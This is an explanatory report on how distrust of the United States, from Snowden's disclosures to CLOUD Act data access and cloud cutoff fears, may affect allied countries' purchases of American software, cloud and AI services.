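# Trust in the United States and the sale of American software and AI to allied countries

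## What allied countries buy from American software firms, and how distrust could reduce it

Governments and companies in the United States' NATO allies, and in treaty partners such as Japan, South Korea and Australia, do much of their work on American software, in American-owned data centres and, increasingly, with American artificial intelligence (AI). Buyers there now ask more often than they used to whether the US government will access their data or cut off their service. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 36* (2026), the minutes of a French parliamentary inquiry, records Henri d'Agrain's testimony that American access to data hardly came up ten years ago. D'Agrain heads the Cigref, an association of large French companies and public bodies that buy IT.

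European politicians discuss these worries as a matter of "digital sovereignty", a state's or organisation's ability to control the digital systems it depends on. Whether the worries have reduced American firms' sales depends on what the firms sell, how buyers pay for it and how easily they could stop using it.

### What the buyer gets and what the seller keeps

The oldest of these products is licensed software, which the customer installs on its own machines and pays for the right to use. If the seller disappears, the software usually keeps working for a while, but without security updates, and a subscription licence eventually lapses.

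A cloud service is computing, storage or software that customers rent over the internet from a provider's data centres. Warso and Singh (2026) describe three layers of cloud services in *Cloud infrastructure as a foundation for digital sovereignty*, a brief for the think tank Open Future. The bottom layer is raw computing power, the middle layer is ready-made environments for building applications, such as databases and development tools, and the top layer is finished programs such as email. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google, the largest providers or "hyperscalers", sell all the layers as one bundle.

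AI models mostly reach customers the same way. The user's text goes to a data centre, the model runs there, and only the answer comes back. Some developers publish models that anyone can download, but American companies generally keep their frontier models, the most capable ones available, on servers they control. D'Agrain told the Assemblée nationale that AI is a cloud service like any other, and put infrastructure at about 80% of its full cost.

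The seller of a machine tool gives up control of it on delivery, but the provider of a rented service still holds the customer's data and accounts, controls updates, and can switch everything off. The buyer therefore has to trust both the provider and the government with legal authority over that provider for years to come.

### How large the trade is

The Economist's *How Europe is fighting for digital sovereignty* (2026) puts euro-zone imports of intellectual-property services from America at $200bn a year and rising. It also reports that Germany's federal government pays Microsoft almost half a billion euros a year in licence fees, and that large French companies buy more than $50bn of software and cloud services from American firms.

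The $200bn is a poor measure of software sales. *Looking beyond trade in goods* (Castelletti-Font and Lalliard, 2026), a note for the French central bank, explains that these payments cover drug patents as well as software, and that most of them pass between parts of the same multinational. For example, a subsidiary in Ireland sells to customers across Europe, then pays royalties to its American parent. Ireland alone imported €141bn of such services from the United States in 2024. Emter, Fidora and colleagues (2026) at the European Central Bank attribute almost 90% of the euro area's services deficit with the United States to American multinationals in *The narrowing of the euro area current account balance in 2025*. They also think payments for AI and cloud services probably helped to raise imports in 2025. The totals are also in doubt, because Pastoris and Schmitz found in *Mind the gap*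 that the large intellectual-property payments recorded in the euro area since 2020 have no counterpart in American statistics.

The French figure comes from a different kind of study, *La Dépendance technologique aux softwares & cloud services américains* (2025), which the Cigref commissioned from the consultancy Asterès. Asterès considered trade data inadequate because, in the data it used, only €2.4bn of France's €25.7bn in computer service imports came directly from the United States, while €7.4bn came from Ireland. It instead interviewed the heads of IT at six large French companies. These companies spent about 2.2% of turnover on cloud and software, and 83% of that went to American suppliers. Asterès assumed that small firms spend half as much relative to turnover, which gave €66bn a year for all French companies, including €54bn spent with American firms. It then used France's 16%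 share of the EU economy to estimate spending across the Union at €400bn, with €330bn going to American firms. Finally, it assumed that 80% of the value in those American sales arises in the United States, which gave €264bn.

The €264bn figure is cited widely in European politics, often with the wrong label. D'Agrain himself told the Assemblée nationale that Europeans spend €264bn a year with American firms and that this is 83% of their purchases. In the study, the purchases are €330bn, and €264bn is the 80% of them that benefits the American economy. Asterès calls that 80% the least certain of its inputs.

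Asterès based its estimate on only six interviews, and its client, an association of buyers, has an interest in showing that dependence is expensive. Still, Asterès checked its total against outside estimates of the European market, which range from €300bn to €550bn, and the order of magnitude looks right. The total leaves out households and public administrations. The same French parliamentary inquiry found that ministries get their specialised applications mainly from French suppliers, while the Assemblée nationale describes dependence on three American firms, including Microsoft, for supporting software.

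Sales to allies therefore run to hundreds of billions of euros a year, but nobody knows the total to within 10%. A 5% loss from distrust would be about €16bn a year in the EU alone, but the estimates are too imprecise to detect it.

### Reading the data, stopping the service, using the dependence

People who call American technology "unsafe" may mean any of three quite different things.

One concern is that American authorities will read customers' data. US law, notably the CLOUD Act of 2018, lets them demand data from American providers even when it is stored abroad. D'Agrain also pointed to Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which access is secret, so the customer may never find out. Customers can limit this risk by keeping their most sensitive files elsewhere. According to d'Agrain, most of the large organisations he represents already do this and still use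 American tools for the rest.

Another fear is that a government could have a foreign customer's technology cut off, an ability popularly called a "kill switch". An EU insider told The Economist that the scenario is somewhat cartoonish, though the dependence behind it is real. The usual example is Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, who lost access to his email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. *European Tech Sovereignty and the Security Risks of Decoupling* (Chmura, 2026) points out that a provider may only be obeying the law in such a case, but the user loses the service either way. To guard against a cutoff, the customer needs a second working system, because keeping secrets elsewhere does not keep the service running.

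The remaining fear is that Washington's ability to read an allied government's data or cut off its software would give it leverage in a quarrel over tariffs or the regulation of technology companies, even if it never did either. Chmura quotes Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, who warned that interdependence can become "a source of leverage and control". *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, by Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, explains that a dominant country draws its power from linking threats across separate economic relationships, so that a refusal in one area brings a penalty in another.

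Unlike surveillance or a shutdown, leverage mainly harms the customer's government rather than the customer. A bank that rents American servers suffers if someone reads its files or cuts off its service. If its dependence weakens its government's position in a trade negotiation, the bank hardly notices and has little reason to pay for an alternative. Fear of leverage will therefore probably affect procurement rules and subsidies well before it affects companies' own purchases.

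### Why the buyer cannot simply leave

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) is the best-known account of how such power arises. Farrell and Newman observe that large networks tend to grow lopsided, with a few hubs gaining far more connections than the rest. A state that has legal authority over the hubs, and domestic institutions that let it use that authority, can collect the information that flows through them or deny others access. Farrell and Newman call these the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect. They correspond closely to the fears of reading and stopping.

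According to "Weaponized Interdependence" (2019), the United States could both monitor international bank messaging and cut other states off from it, provided its allies agreed. It could only monitor internet communications, because it lacked institutions that would let it demand the exclusion of other states. The judgement about the internet now looks dated, since Karim Khan, the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, has lost his email because of American sanctions, and in June 2026 a US order cut foreigners off from the newest models of the AI company Anthropic.

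A hub matters only if its customers have no good alternative. Albert Hirschman, an economist who wrote on trade and power in the 1940s, argued that a country's dependence is determined by how well it could find substitutes if the trade stopped. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) credits Hirschman with the idea but argues that nearly everyone since, Hirschman included, has measured the volume of trade instead. The billions in spending cited above have the same limitation, because a country can spend a great deal on something it could easily replace. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026), also by Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, adds that integration itself makes substitutes worse, since scale and specialisation improve the dominant supplier's product relative to its rivals'. In an earlier version of that paper, Clayton and colleagues estimated that a country's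 power rises disproportionately as it nears control of the whole supply of an input. If they are right, buyers could become considerably more secure by moving a modest share of their purchases elsewhere.

Economists call the same predicament between two companies the hold-up problem. A buyer invests in something that is useful only with one supplier, and once the money is spent, the supplier can demand better terms for itself. A buyer who expects this invests less or asks for guarantees first.

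For cloud customers, the sunk investment takes the form of switching costs, which are the money, time and lost function involved in moving to another supplier. Warso and Singh, who favour open-source alternatives, list the main ones. Applications written for one hyperscaler's interfaces need re-engineering to run elsewhere, and providers charge customers for moving data out. Start-ups build on free credits and cannot afford to rebuild when the credits run out. Staff have trained on one company's tools. The EU's Data Act abolishes switching fees from 12 January 2027, but customers will still have to re-engineer their applications.

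A little algebra shows how distrust enters. Let *p* be the yearly price of the American service and *a* the yearly cost of the best alternative, with a penalty added for whatever it does worse. The buyer looks *T* years ahead, puts the chance of a cut-off or a damaging disclosure in that time at *π*, and expects to lose *L* if it happens. Moving costs *S*, once. The buyer stays as long as

*T*(*p* − *a*) + *πL* < *S*.

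Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American product costs €10m a year and an alternative costs €11m, over a five-year horizon, with a possible loss of €200m and a switching cost of €15m. If an existing customer puts the risk of that loss at 1%, the left side is −5 + 2 = −3, and it stays. If its estimate rises to 5%, the left side becomes −5 + 10 = 5, which is still well under 15, so it stays again. A new customer has nothing to move, so its *S* is near zero, and it would buy American at 1% but not at 5%. Distrust should therefore affect new projects long before it affects existing users.

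The inequality also shows that, at a 1% risk, a supplier could raise the price to €13.6m before this customer left. Suppliers seem to be doing something like this. D'Agrain told the Assemblée nationale of a forthcoming Asterès survey of 54 European companies, in which software and cloud prices were rising by nearly 9% a year, against the roughly 2.7% he considered normal. His complaint is about suppliers' market power and would stand even if everyone trusted Washington completely, but the increases are also evidence that few customers can credibly threaten to leave.

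### How far trust has fallen

The *π* in that inequality is a private judgement, and no poll measures it. What pollsters do measure is how the general public sees the United States. Wike, Silver and colleagues (2026), in *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally*, report a Pew Research Center survey of 42,151 people in 36 countries, with interviews between February and May 2026. These are the shares who called the United States a very or somewhat reliable partner to their country:

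| Country | 2021 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 68% | 83% | 35% |
| Sweden | 62% | 83% | 31% |
| Netherlands | 80% | 88% | 41% |
| Germany | 72% | 83% | 39% |
| France | 65% | 62% | 27% |
| United Kingdom | 72% | 82% | 49% |
| Australia | 63% | 79% | 37% |
| Japan | 76% | 76% | 59% |
| South Korea | 58% | 83% | 57% |
| Hungary | no data | 59% | 65% |

Ratings of American reliability have fallen very far since 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine, but that year was a high point in several of these countries. South Koreans now rate American reliability about the same as they did in 2021. In Canada and most of western Europe, ratings are far below their levels in both 2021 and 2022.

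The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, polled 15 European countries in May 2026. *Home alone* (Kobzová and Zerka, 2026) reports that 11% of respondents regarded the United States as an ally, half the share in November 2024. Half called it a "necessary partner", and a quarter called it a rival or adversary. In a March 2026 survey reported in the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Europe's Call for Greater independence* (2026), 58% of EU citizens mistrusted the United States.

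Allied opinion of American leadership has recovered before. According to Gallup's *U.S. Leadership Approval Drops Among NATO Allies*, median approval across 31 NATO countries averaged 45% under Barack Obama, 22% in Donald Trump's first term and 39% under Joe Biden, then fell by 14 points to 21% in 2025. Most of the ECFR's respondents expect relations to improve once Trump leaves office. A company signing a five-year cloud contract may expect the same and wait for relations to improve, or it may see a risk in depending on a country whose reliability changes with each election.

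Governments' own judgements are harder to observe, because governments seldom publish their risk assessments and their public statements have other purposes. A government that hopes to build up a domestic cloud industry has reason to exaggerate its doubts, while one that depends on American troops has reason to hide them. The Economist describes a fear in Europe of alienating America and putting NATO at further risk.

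### Four ways distrust could reduce sales

Lost contracts, where a buyer drops an American supplier or passes one over, are the easiest effect to see. France's Health Data Hub, a public body that pools medical records for research, first built its platform on Microsoft's cloud. In 2026 it ran a tender and chose the French provider Scaleway, a witness told the Assemblée nationale. But a lost contract doesn't always show distrust, since a customer may leave over price or because the law requires it.

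Slower growth is much harder to detect. Suppose a provider's European sales would have grown by 20% a year, but distrust holds growth to 15%. After three years, sales are 12% lower than they would have been, yet the provider's accounts show an increase of about 50%. To measure the loss, an analyst has to estimate what sales would have been without the distrust, while AI is also expanding the market.

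Distrust can also reduce what the seller earns from customers who stay. In the worked example, an increase in perceived risk from 1% to 5% cuts the highest price the supplier can charge from €13.6m to €12m, though no customer leaves. The supplier may offer concessions instead of a lower price. The Economist reports that Microsoft has pledged to keep its European customers connected and to challenge American demands for their data in court, and that the German armed forces have bought a Google cloud with no connection to the public internet. Such concessions cost money to provide and appear in the accounts, if at all, as lower margins.

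Lastly, the purchase can move to a local partner of the same American firm. This already happens to some extent. A Microsoft representative told the Assemblée nationale that resellers and integrators, rather than the company itself, bid for public contracts in France. Microsoft estimates that its partners take in nearly €6 for every euro it bills. A "sovereign cloud", a service built or contracted so that a foreign government cannot easily read its data or shut it down, can take the arrangement further, with a domestic company running American software in domestic data centres. The American firm gives up some revenue but keeps the licence fee. The customer gains some protection but, as Chmura points out, still depends on the vendor's updates and licensing. Counting contracts by the signing company's nationality would therefore show a loss for the United States, even though American firms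 might lose almost no licence fees.

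## The Snowden disclosures of 2013 and the losses that were forecast

In June 2013 newspapers began to publish secret documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), had copied and given to journalists. The documents that hurt technology companies most described PRISM, a programme for collecting foreigners' emails and other communications from American internet services. PRISM rested on Section 702, which Henri d'Agrain was still raising with French parliamentarians in 2026. The disclosures are a useful test of how distrust affects sales, because analysts forecast losses within weeks and enough time has passed to check those forecasts.

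### What PRISM was, and what people abroad heard

Cameron Kerry, who was acting secretary of commerce when the Snowden story broke, writes in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (2026) that the White House was slow to see a commercial problem. The first reports described an NSA slide with the logos of several American internet companies, and falsely claimed that the agency was "tapping directly into the central servers" of those companies. Under PRISM, the companies handed over the communications of particular accounts in response to legal demands from the government. Kerry thinks the error fed a suspicion that American intelligence was watching all transatlantic traffic.

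The next day President Obama tried to calm Americans by saying that PRISM "does not apply to U.S. citizens". Foreign customers could infer that it applied to them. Kerry recalls that they began to look for European providers and data centres in Europe while the White House was still discussing the leak only as a matter of national security.

Kerry tells this story to criticise the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, so he has a reason to make the parallel look close. Foreign buyers still had a real grievance after the error about the servers was corrected. Castro and McQuinn (2015), in *Beyond the USA Freedom Act*, describe PRISM as warrantless access to users' data, and the NSA did not tell the people it targeted. They also list Bullrun, an NSA programme to undermine encryption standards. Moving files to a data centre in Frankfurt does not protect them from Bullrun, since any weakness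 is in the software wherever it runs.

### ITIF's $35 billion

The forecast that later writers kept returning to came out in August 2013 from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that argues for policies to encourage innovation. Castro (2013), in *How Much Will PRISM Cost the U.S. Cloud Computing Industry?*, put the loss to American cloud providers at between $21.5bn and $35bn over three years. Daniel Castro took forecasts of cloud spending outside the United States, mostly from the research firm Gartner, and asked how much of it American firms would win with and without the leak:

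| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud spending outside the US | $75.9bn | $84.8bn | $113.9bn |
| American share expected before PRISM | 85% | 80% | 75% |
| American share after PRISM, low estimate | 80% | 73% | 65% |
| American share after PRISM, high estimate | 80% | 70% | 55% |
| Loss, low estimate | $3.8bn | $6.4bn | $11.4bn |
| Loss, high estimate | $3.8bn | $8.5bn | $22.8bn |

Each loss is the size of the market multiplied by the gap between the two shares. For 2016 the high estimate is 113.9 × (75% − 55%) = $22.8bn, about two thirds of the $35bn total. Castro's 10% and 20% are percentage points of market share, equivalent to 13% and 27% of the $85.4bn he expected American firms to sell abroad in 2016.

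The forecast in the table is hard to check afterwards for two reasons. Castro expected the American share to fall by ten points between 2014 and 2016 even without Snowden's leaks, so a decline of that size would not be evidence that the leaks had an effect. In his low estimate, American firms' foreign sales still grow from $60.7bn to $74bn, so the loss would not appear in their accounts.

Castro based his forecast on a survey that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, ran among its members in June and July 2013. Of the respondents outside the United States, 10% said they had cancelled a project with an American cloud provider and 56% said they were less likely to use one. He concluded that American firms could "reasonably" expect to lose 10 to 20% of the foreign market.

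The survey answers are weak evidence of how much market share American firms would lose. A company that cancels one project may keep ten others, and the cancelled project may go to another American supplier or to nobody. The 56% were describing how they felt a few weeks after the news, and members of a security association probably think about spying more than the average buyer does. Castro admitted that the data were "still thin". His figures are better read as a worked scenario of how much money American firms would lose if their market share fell by a given amount.

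ITIF's own staff soon began treating its $35bn estimate as a likely minimum. In June 2015 Castro and Alan McQuinn wrote that the cost would "likely far exceed" $35bn and that the whole technology industry had suffered, not just the cloud, but they gave no new total. Castro told Fortune (2015) that he couldn't cap the figure because he saw no end to the losses. Two months later McQuinn (2015) argued in the newspaper Roll Call that American firms had lost global market share and had "likely" lost more than $35bn as a result. He was describing an assumption about 2016 as a loss that had already happened, and nobody at ITIF had added up any sales.

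### Forrester's $180 billion, and its $500 million

Forrester, a market research company, at first thought Castro's estimate was too low. *The Cost of PRISM Will Be Larger Than ITIF Projects*, a blog post it published in August 2013, added three losses to his $35bn. American providers would lose $10bn because American companies would also avoid them for overseas business. Cloud providers outside the United States would lose $35bn, because other governments spy too and customers would come to fear them as well. Hosting and outsourcing firms outside the United States would lose roughly $100bn, since Forrester estimated their market at three times the size of the cloud market. The total was $180bn, or about a quarter of the IT services market in 2016.

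Only $45bn of the $180bn in losses forecast in the post would fall on American cloud providers. The other $135bn would fall on their foreign competitors, so the forecast mostly describes customers giving up on cloud computing altogether and has little to do with distrust of the United States in particular. It also depended on customers caring more about spying than about the benefits of the cloud, and the post called the result "probably unrealistic". Even so, *Impact of NSA Surveillance on US Cloud Providers Not as Bad* (Henderson, 2015) described it as a prediction that US cloud providers could lose up to $180bn, which is how people usually repeat it.

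Forrester surveyed buyers in the summer of 2014 and estimated, in *PRISM's Business Impact*, that American cloud and outsourcing vendors would lose $47bn of potential revenue over three years. Henderson quotes Forrester's analyst Edward Ferrara as putting the cloud's share at just over $500m for 2014 to 2016, about a fortieth of Castro's low estimate. Nearly all the rest would have to come from outsourcing, which PRISM did not directly affect.

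SiliconANGLE's *NSA spying caused 9 percent of foreign firms to dump U.S. clouds* (2015) reports a survey in which Forrester asked 1,668 technology decision-makers outside the United States whether their company had halted or reduced spending with American firms for internet-based services because of security concerns. 26% said yes, and 34% of those 427 people cited fear of spying by intelligence agencies as a reason. Others wanted to support businesses at home or had to obey rules on where data may be stored. Multiplying 26% by 34% gives the 9% in the headline, although "dump" is too strong for companies that may only have reduced their spending. On average, they had only about a third of their data in American clouds to begin with.

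According to Forrester, customers stayed and protected themselves. About 90% of those surveyed had taken steps to encrypt their data. This fits the inequality in the previous section, because encryption reduces the expected loss from disclosure at a fraction of the cost of moving. It works best where the provider only stores the files and the customer alone holds the key.

Forrester's $500m is probably too low. A company that would have bought from Amazon in 2014 but chose a local provider from the start had not halted or reduced anything, so it would have answered no. The survey therefore misses new customers, who are the most likely to respond to distrust. Forrester's figure is still better than Castro's, because it rests on what buyers said they had done over a year, while Castro's extends a reaction from the first weeks.

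### Germany and Verizon

In June 2014 Germany's interior ministry announced that it was ending a contract with the American telecoms company Verizon. Fox Business' *German Gov't Cancels Verizon Contract in Wake of U.S. Spying Row* quotes the ministry's statement, which cited more dangerous viruses and the ties "revealed between foreign intelligence agencies and firms". Help Net Security's *Germany cancels Verizon's government contract due to spying fears* reports that the ministry's spokesman, Tobias Plate, called Verizon's apparent legal obligations to the NSA "one of the reasons". According to Benton's *Germany Favors Deutsche Telekom to Replace Ousted Verizon* (2014), Plate added that the government preferred German companies because it wanted to regain "technological sovereignty".

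The German government stated its motive more plainly than most buyers do, but it had decided before the Snowden disclosures to replace the network that Verizon ran for federal agencies. The Bundesregierung's *Gesamtstrategie IT-Netze der öffentlichen Verwaltung* (2013), a report to parliament's budget committee from March of that year, lists the network among those to be replaced by a single new one, Netze des Bundes. The government had already awarded the new network's backbone to T-Systems, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, on security grounds.

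In October 2014, officials answered written questions from opposition members in the Bundestag's *Abhörsicheres Kommunikationsnetz des Bundes*. They traced the planning of the federal government's secure communications network to a 2007 survey. They said that foreign spying made higher security essential and that the existing plan already provided for it. Verizon was still one of the suppliers then.

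So Verizon would probably have lost this work anyway. The disclosures seem to have ruled out an American successor and given the ministry a popular reason for a decision it had largely made. The sum was also small. The March 2013 report appears to put the running cost of Verizon's network at about €12m a year, less than a thousandth of even Castro's low estimate for 2014 to 2016.

Verizon's German subsidiary replied that Washington could not compel it to produce data stored outside the United States, but the CLOUD Act established in 2018 that Washington could.

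### Brazil and Boeing

The largest single contract on ITIF's list is Brazil's $4.5bn order for 36 fighter jets, for which it chose the Swedish company Saab over Boeing and France's Dassault in December 2013. Reuters (2013) reported that news of American spying on Brazilians had helped derail Boeing's bid. Time's *Brazil Snubs U.S.-Based Boeing In Retaliation For NSA Spying* repeats an anonymous Brazilian official's remark that "the NSA problem ruined it for the Americans". Welber Barral, a former Brazilian trade secretary, said in a Bloomberg report carried by The Irish Times that Boeing would have won if the government had decided a year earlier.

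Celso Amorim, Brazil's defence minister, gave performance, cost and Saab's willingness to transfer technology as the reasons for choosing its Gripen. Ministers give such reasons whatever their motives, but earlier evidence supports him. AIN (2010), an aviation news service, reported in February 2010 that Brazil's air force had ranked the Gripen first and Boeing's F-18 second after a ten-month technical study. Saab was asking $6bn for the full package, against Boeing's $7.7bn. Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, also says that the air force's final evaluation had put the Gripen ahead by 2010. However, the Polish aviation magazine Altair described leaked tender documents in which the air force preferred Boeing's aircraft.

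Most likely, Saab had a strong bid all along and the choice among the three bidders was political. The NSA had reportedly spied on President Dilma Rousseff's government, and she could hardly award Boeing the contract three months after publicly complaining about the spying. Barral may well be right that she would otherwise have chosen Boeing, but this is his guess about a decision that Brazilian governments had put off for years.

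The contract also shows an earlier source of distrust, unrelated to surveillance. AIN noted that Washington had recently vetoed a sale of Brazilian trainer aircraft to Venezuela because they contained American technology, and that this counted against Boeing. Brazilian officers had learned that buying American parts gives Washington a say in what the buyer does with them.

### Cisco and Salesforce

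Cisco, which makes the routers and switches that carry internet traffic, reported in November 2013 that orders from emerging markets had fallen 12% in a year, with Russia down 30%, Brazil 25%, and China, India and Mexico 18% each. Two quarters earlier, emerging-market orders had been growing at 13%. In Cisco's *Q1 2014 Earnings Call Transcript* (2013), a Barclays analyst asks whether NSA spying was part of the explanation.

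John Chambers, Cisco's chief executive, said the Snowden disclosures were affecting business in China but that their effect across emerging markets was "fairly nominal". He blamed falling sales on slowing economies and hesitant customers. Rob Lloyd, the head of sales, said the issue was not having a material impact but was making customers stop and rethink. Castro and McQuinn quote only Chambers's sentence about China, and they present it as him blaming the NSA for steep falls in sales.

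The order figures mostly support Chambers, though he had an interest in denying that foreign governments were turning against his products. Orders from American telecoms and cable operators fell by 10% in the same quarter, which distrust of Washington can't explain. Customers wanted to test Cisco's new router models first, and the company was deliberately giving up low-profit sales of television set-top boxes. Two quarters later, according to *思科 (CSCO) 2014 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of Cisco's earnings call on a Taiwanese investment site, Chinese orders were down only 8% and Indian orders 1%, while Brazil and Russia were still down by more than a quarter. Orders were therefore recovering faster in China, the one country where Chambers had accepted that the NSA mattered, than in Brazil or Russia. Frank Calderoni, Cisco's finance chief, told Reuters that politics and economics were hard to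 separate, according to BIIA, an association of business information companies. That seems right, at least for Brazil and Russia.

The results of Salesforce, which rents out software for managing customers, contradict ITIF's account of the company. Castro and McQuinn say that Salesforce "faced major short-term sales losses" and ran a $124m deficit in the quarter after the revelations. Salesforce (2013) reported that its revenue in that quarter rose by 36% to $1.08bn, helped in part by an acquisition, and the company raised its forecast for the year. The deficit was real, but it was smaller than the $220m the company had lost in the same quarter of 2012, according to eWeek's *Salesforce Revenue Up 36 Percent, Gets Closer to Profitability*. Castro and McQuinn also say that a German insurance company turned Salesforce down after the leak, but Salesforce could lose that customer and still grow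 fast.

The most believable item on their list is small. At Servint, a web-hosting company in Virginia, customers abroad fell from 60% of the business to nearly 30%. Moving a website to another host is cheap, so customers who lose trust can leave quickly. Artmotion, a Swiss hosting company, told reporters that its revenue rose by 45% in the month after the leak.

Most of the larger losses on the list were in China, Russia and Brazil, none of them NATO members. China's government had its own reasons to push out American suppliers, and Castro and McQuinn themselves argue that Chinese lawmakers used the Snowden disclosures as cover. Cisco's orders in central Europe grew in the same quarter that its emerging-market business fell sharply. The list's examples from allied countries are Verizon, some start-ups and a survey in which 25% of British and Canadian businesses planned to pull data out of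 the United States.

A convincing estimate would compare American firms' sales with those of non-American rivals selling the same products in the same countries, before and after June 2013, and check whether the gap widened most in the countries where the news caused the most anger. Neither Castro nor Forrester tried this. New America's *Surveillance Costs* (2014), a study from another Washington think tank, lists harms, as ITIF's does. Without such a comparison, a fall in Cisco's orders or a rise in Salesforce's revenue can support almost any view of what the disclosures cost.

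### What governments did, and Microsoft's German trustee

Several governments responded by proposing data localisation rules, which require certain data to stay within a given territory. Brazil went furthest among the democracies. After the disclosures, Rousseff's government added a clause to the Marco Civil, an internet rights bill already before Congress. The clause would have let the government require foreign internet companies to store Brazilians' data in Brazil. The companies and many deputies objected, and the government withdrew it in March 2014 to get the bill through the lower house. The law that Congress passed the following month applies Brazilian privacy rules to data collected in Brazil, wherever the company stores it.

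German Chancellor Angela Merkel called for what Kerry describes as a "European internet", so that emails between Europeans would not have to cross the Atlantic. Others proposed a "Schengen area for data", named after the zone in which Europeans travel without passport checks. Neither proposal became law. Keeping traffic inside Europe would have done little to protect users whose email provider was American. Castro had also pointed out in 2013 that German law let the country's own intelligence service monitor telecommunications without a court order.

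France put €150m into two domestic cloud companies, Cloudwatt and Numergy. Castro and McQuinn present this as a reaction to the NSA, but Castro's 2013 paper cites a French state investment in a cloud venture that was already under way in 2011. Also in 2011, telecoms executives in Germany were using the USA PATRIOT Act, an American anti-terrorism law, as a sales argument. Snowden's disclosures gave a much larger audience to people who had long wanted a national cloud.

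The Obama administration's main concession was a presidential directive of January 2014, which extended some privacy safeguards to foreigners and limited the uses of data collected in bulk. According to Kerry, the government also declassified a lot of information and appointed outside experts to review its surveillance. Companies began to publish reports showing how few intelligence requests they received. Congress passed the USA Freedom Act in 2015, but its central reform, ending the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, did not help foreign customers. PRISM continued, and the EU's highest court has since struck down two agreements on transferring personal data to the United States.

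American companies did more for their foreign customers than Congress did. Amazon started to hold European customers' data in Germany, and Apple and Salesforce began building data centres abroad. Microsoft went further in November 2015, when it announced a German version of its cloud with T-Systems as trustee for the customers' data. The data stayed in two data centres in Germany, and Microsoft's staff could reach it only with permission from T-Systems or the customer. If American authorities ordered Microsoft to produce a file, the company could answer that it had no means of getting it. This was one of the first sovereign clouds from a hyperscaler, and its contractual limits on access directly addressed the fear of surveillance.

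Microsoft's German trustee service cost more than its ordinary cloud and received new features later. It also had no connection to the rest of Microsoft's worldwide network, so a company with offices in several countries could not run everything in one place. In August 2018 Microsoft stopped accepting new customers, explaining that customers' needs had shifted and that the isolation of the German cloud limited what it could offer them. Microsoft opened ordinary data centres in Germany under its own control instead, and closed the trustee service in October 2021.

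## American legal access to data held abroad: the CLOUD Act and the Schrems rulings

Verizon's German subsidiary relied on storing data in Europe to protect it from American courts, but this now offers almost no protection. An arrangement like Microsoft's German trustee service would still offer some, because those courts now consider who controls the data.

### Localisation before Snowden

Some governments relied on where data was stored to protect it years before 2013. In 2004 British Columbia planned to hire the American company Maximus to run its public health insurance. A public employees' union sued to stop the deal. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 let the FBI obtain business records under secret court orders, and the union feared that an American parent company would have to hand over Canadians' medical files. The province's privacy commissioner held an inquiry. In October 2004 the legislature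 required public bodies to keep personal information in Canada and allow access to it only from there, with some exceptions. Nova Scotia passed a similar law in 2006.

Maximus got the ten-year contract anyway, through a Canadian subsidiary that had to keep the records in Canada. The rule caused more trouble for schools and hospitals that later wanted ordinary American cloud software. British Columbia suspended parts of the rule during the pandemic so that public bodies could use online tools, and relaxed it permanently in 2021.

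### The warrant for a mailbox in Dublin

In December 2013 a magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for an email account that prosecutors had linked to drug trafficking. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States but refused to produce the emails. These were in its Dublin data centre because the company stored mail according to the country users gave when they signed up.

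Both sides agreed that a Microsoft employee in the United States could retrieve the messages stored in Dublin. The government argued that a warrant under the Stored Communications Act of 1986 works much like a subpoena, so a company must produce whatever it controls, and that the disclosure would take place in the United States. Microsoft replied that American statutes do not apply abroad unless Congress makes that clear, and that the police should ask Ireland for help under the two countries' legal assistance treaty. Two judges in New York sided with the government, but in July 2016 an appeals court ruled for Microsoft, reasoning that the Act protects users' privacy and that the intrusion would happen in Dublin.

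That ruling let a suspect avoid an American warrant by giving a false country at sign-up. It also worked badly for Google, which moved pieces of files between data centres automatically and couldn't always tell which country a message was in. Several other federal judges declined to follow it. The Supreme Court heard the government's appeal in February 2018, but before the Court ruled, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which Microsoft had supported, as part of a large spending bill. Prosecutors obtained a new warrant under the Act, and in April the Court dropped the case as moot.

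### What the CLOUD Act requires, and when a provider may object

The Act requires a provider to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report* explains that this applies to any provider with "minimum contacts" with the United States, so a European company with American business may be covered. The police still have to convince a judge that an account probably holds evidence of a crime before they can get its contents.

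The Act gives providers 14 days to ask a court to cancel or change an order. The provider must reasonably believe that the customer is not American and does not live in the United States, and that disclosure risks breaking the law of a "qualifying" foreign government. A government qualifies only if it has a data access agreement with Washington. The judge then weighs American interests against the other country's, which lawyers call a comity analysis. Microsoft lists Britain and Australia as having such agreements, and says negotiations with Canada and the EU have been announced.

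If the customer is Danish or French, the provider cannot use the CLOUD Act's procedure for challenging a demand for data. It can still raise comity (respect for foreign law) under older case law, which the Act left in place, but judges have wide discretion. Under Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a foreign court's order is not enough by itself to justify handing over personal data. Unless a treaty or another ground in the regulation covers the disclosure, the provider has to break either American or European law.

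The agreements mostly benefit the partner country's police. British investigators used to send requests through the US Department of Justice and an American court, which was slow. In serious criminal cases, they can now send orders directly to American companies. Microsoft received between 500 and 999 of these British orders for content in the first half of 2025.

### Section 702

The CLOUD Act concerns criminal investigations. Intelligence agencies have a separate power under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress added in 2008 and is the legal basis for the PRISM programme. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification describing the surveillance and the procedures for it. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance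 Court reviews the certification and can approve it for up to a year. The government can then direct providers to help it collect the communications of foreigners abroad.

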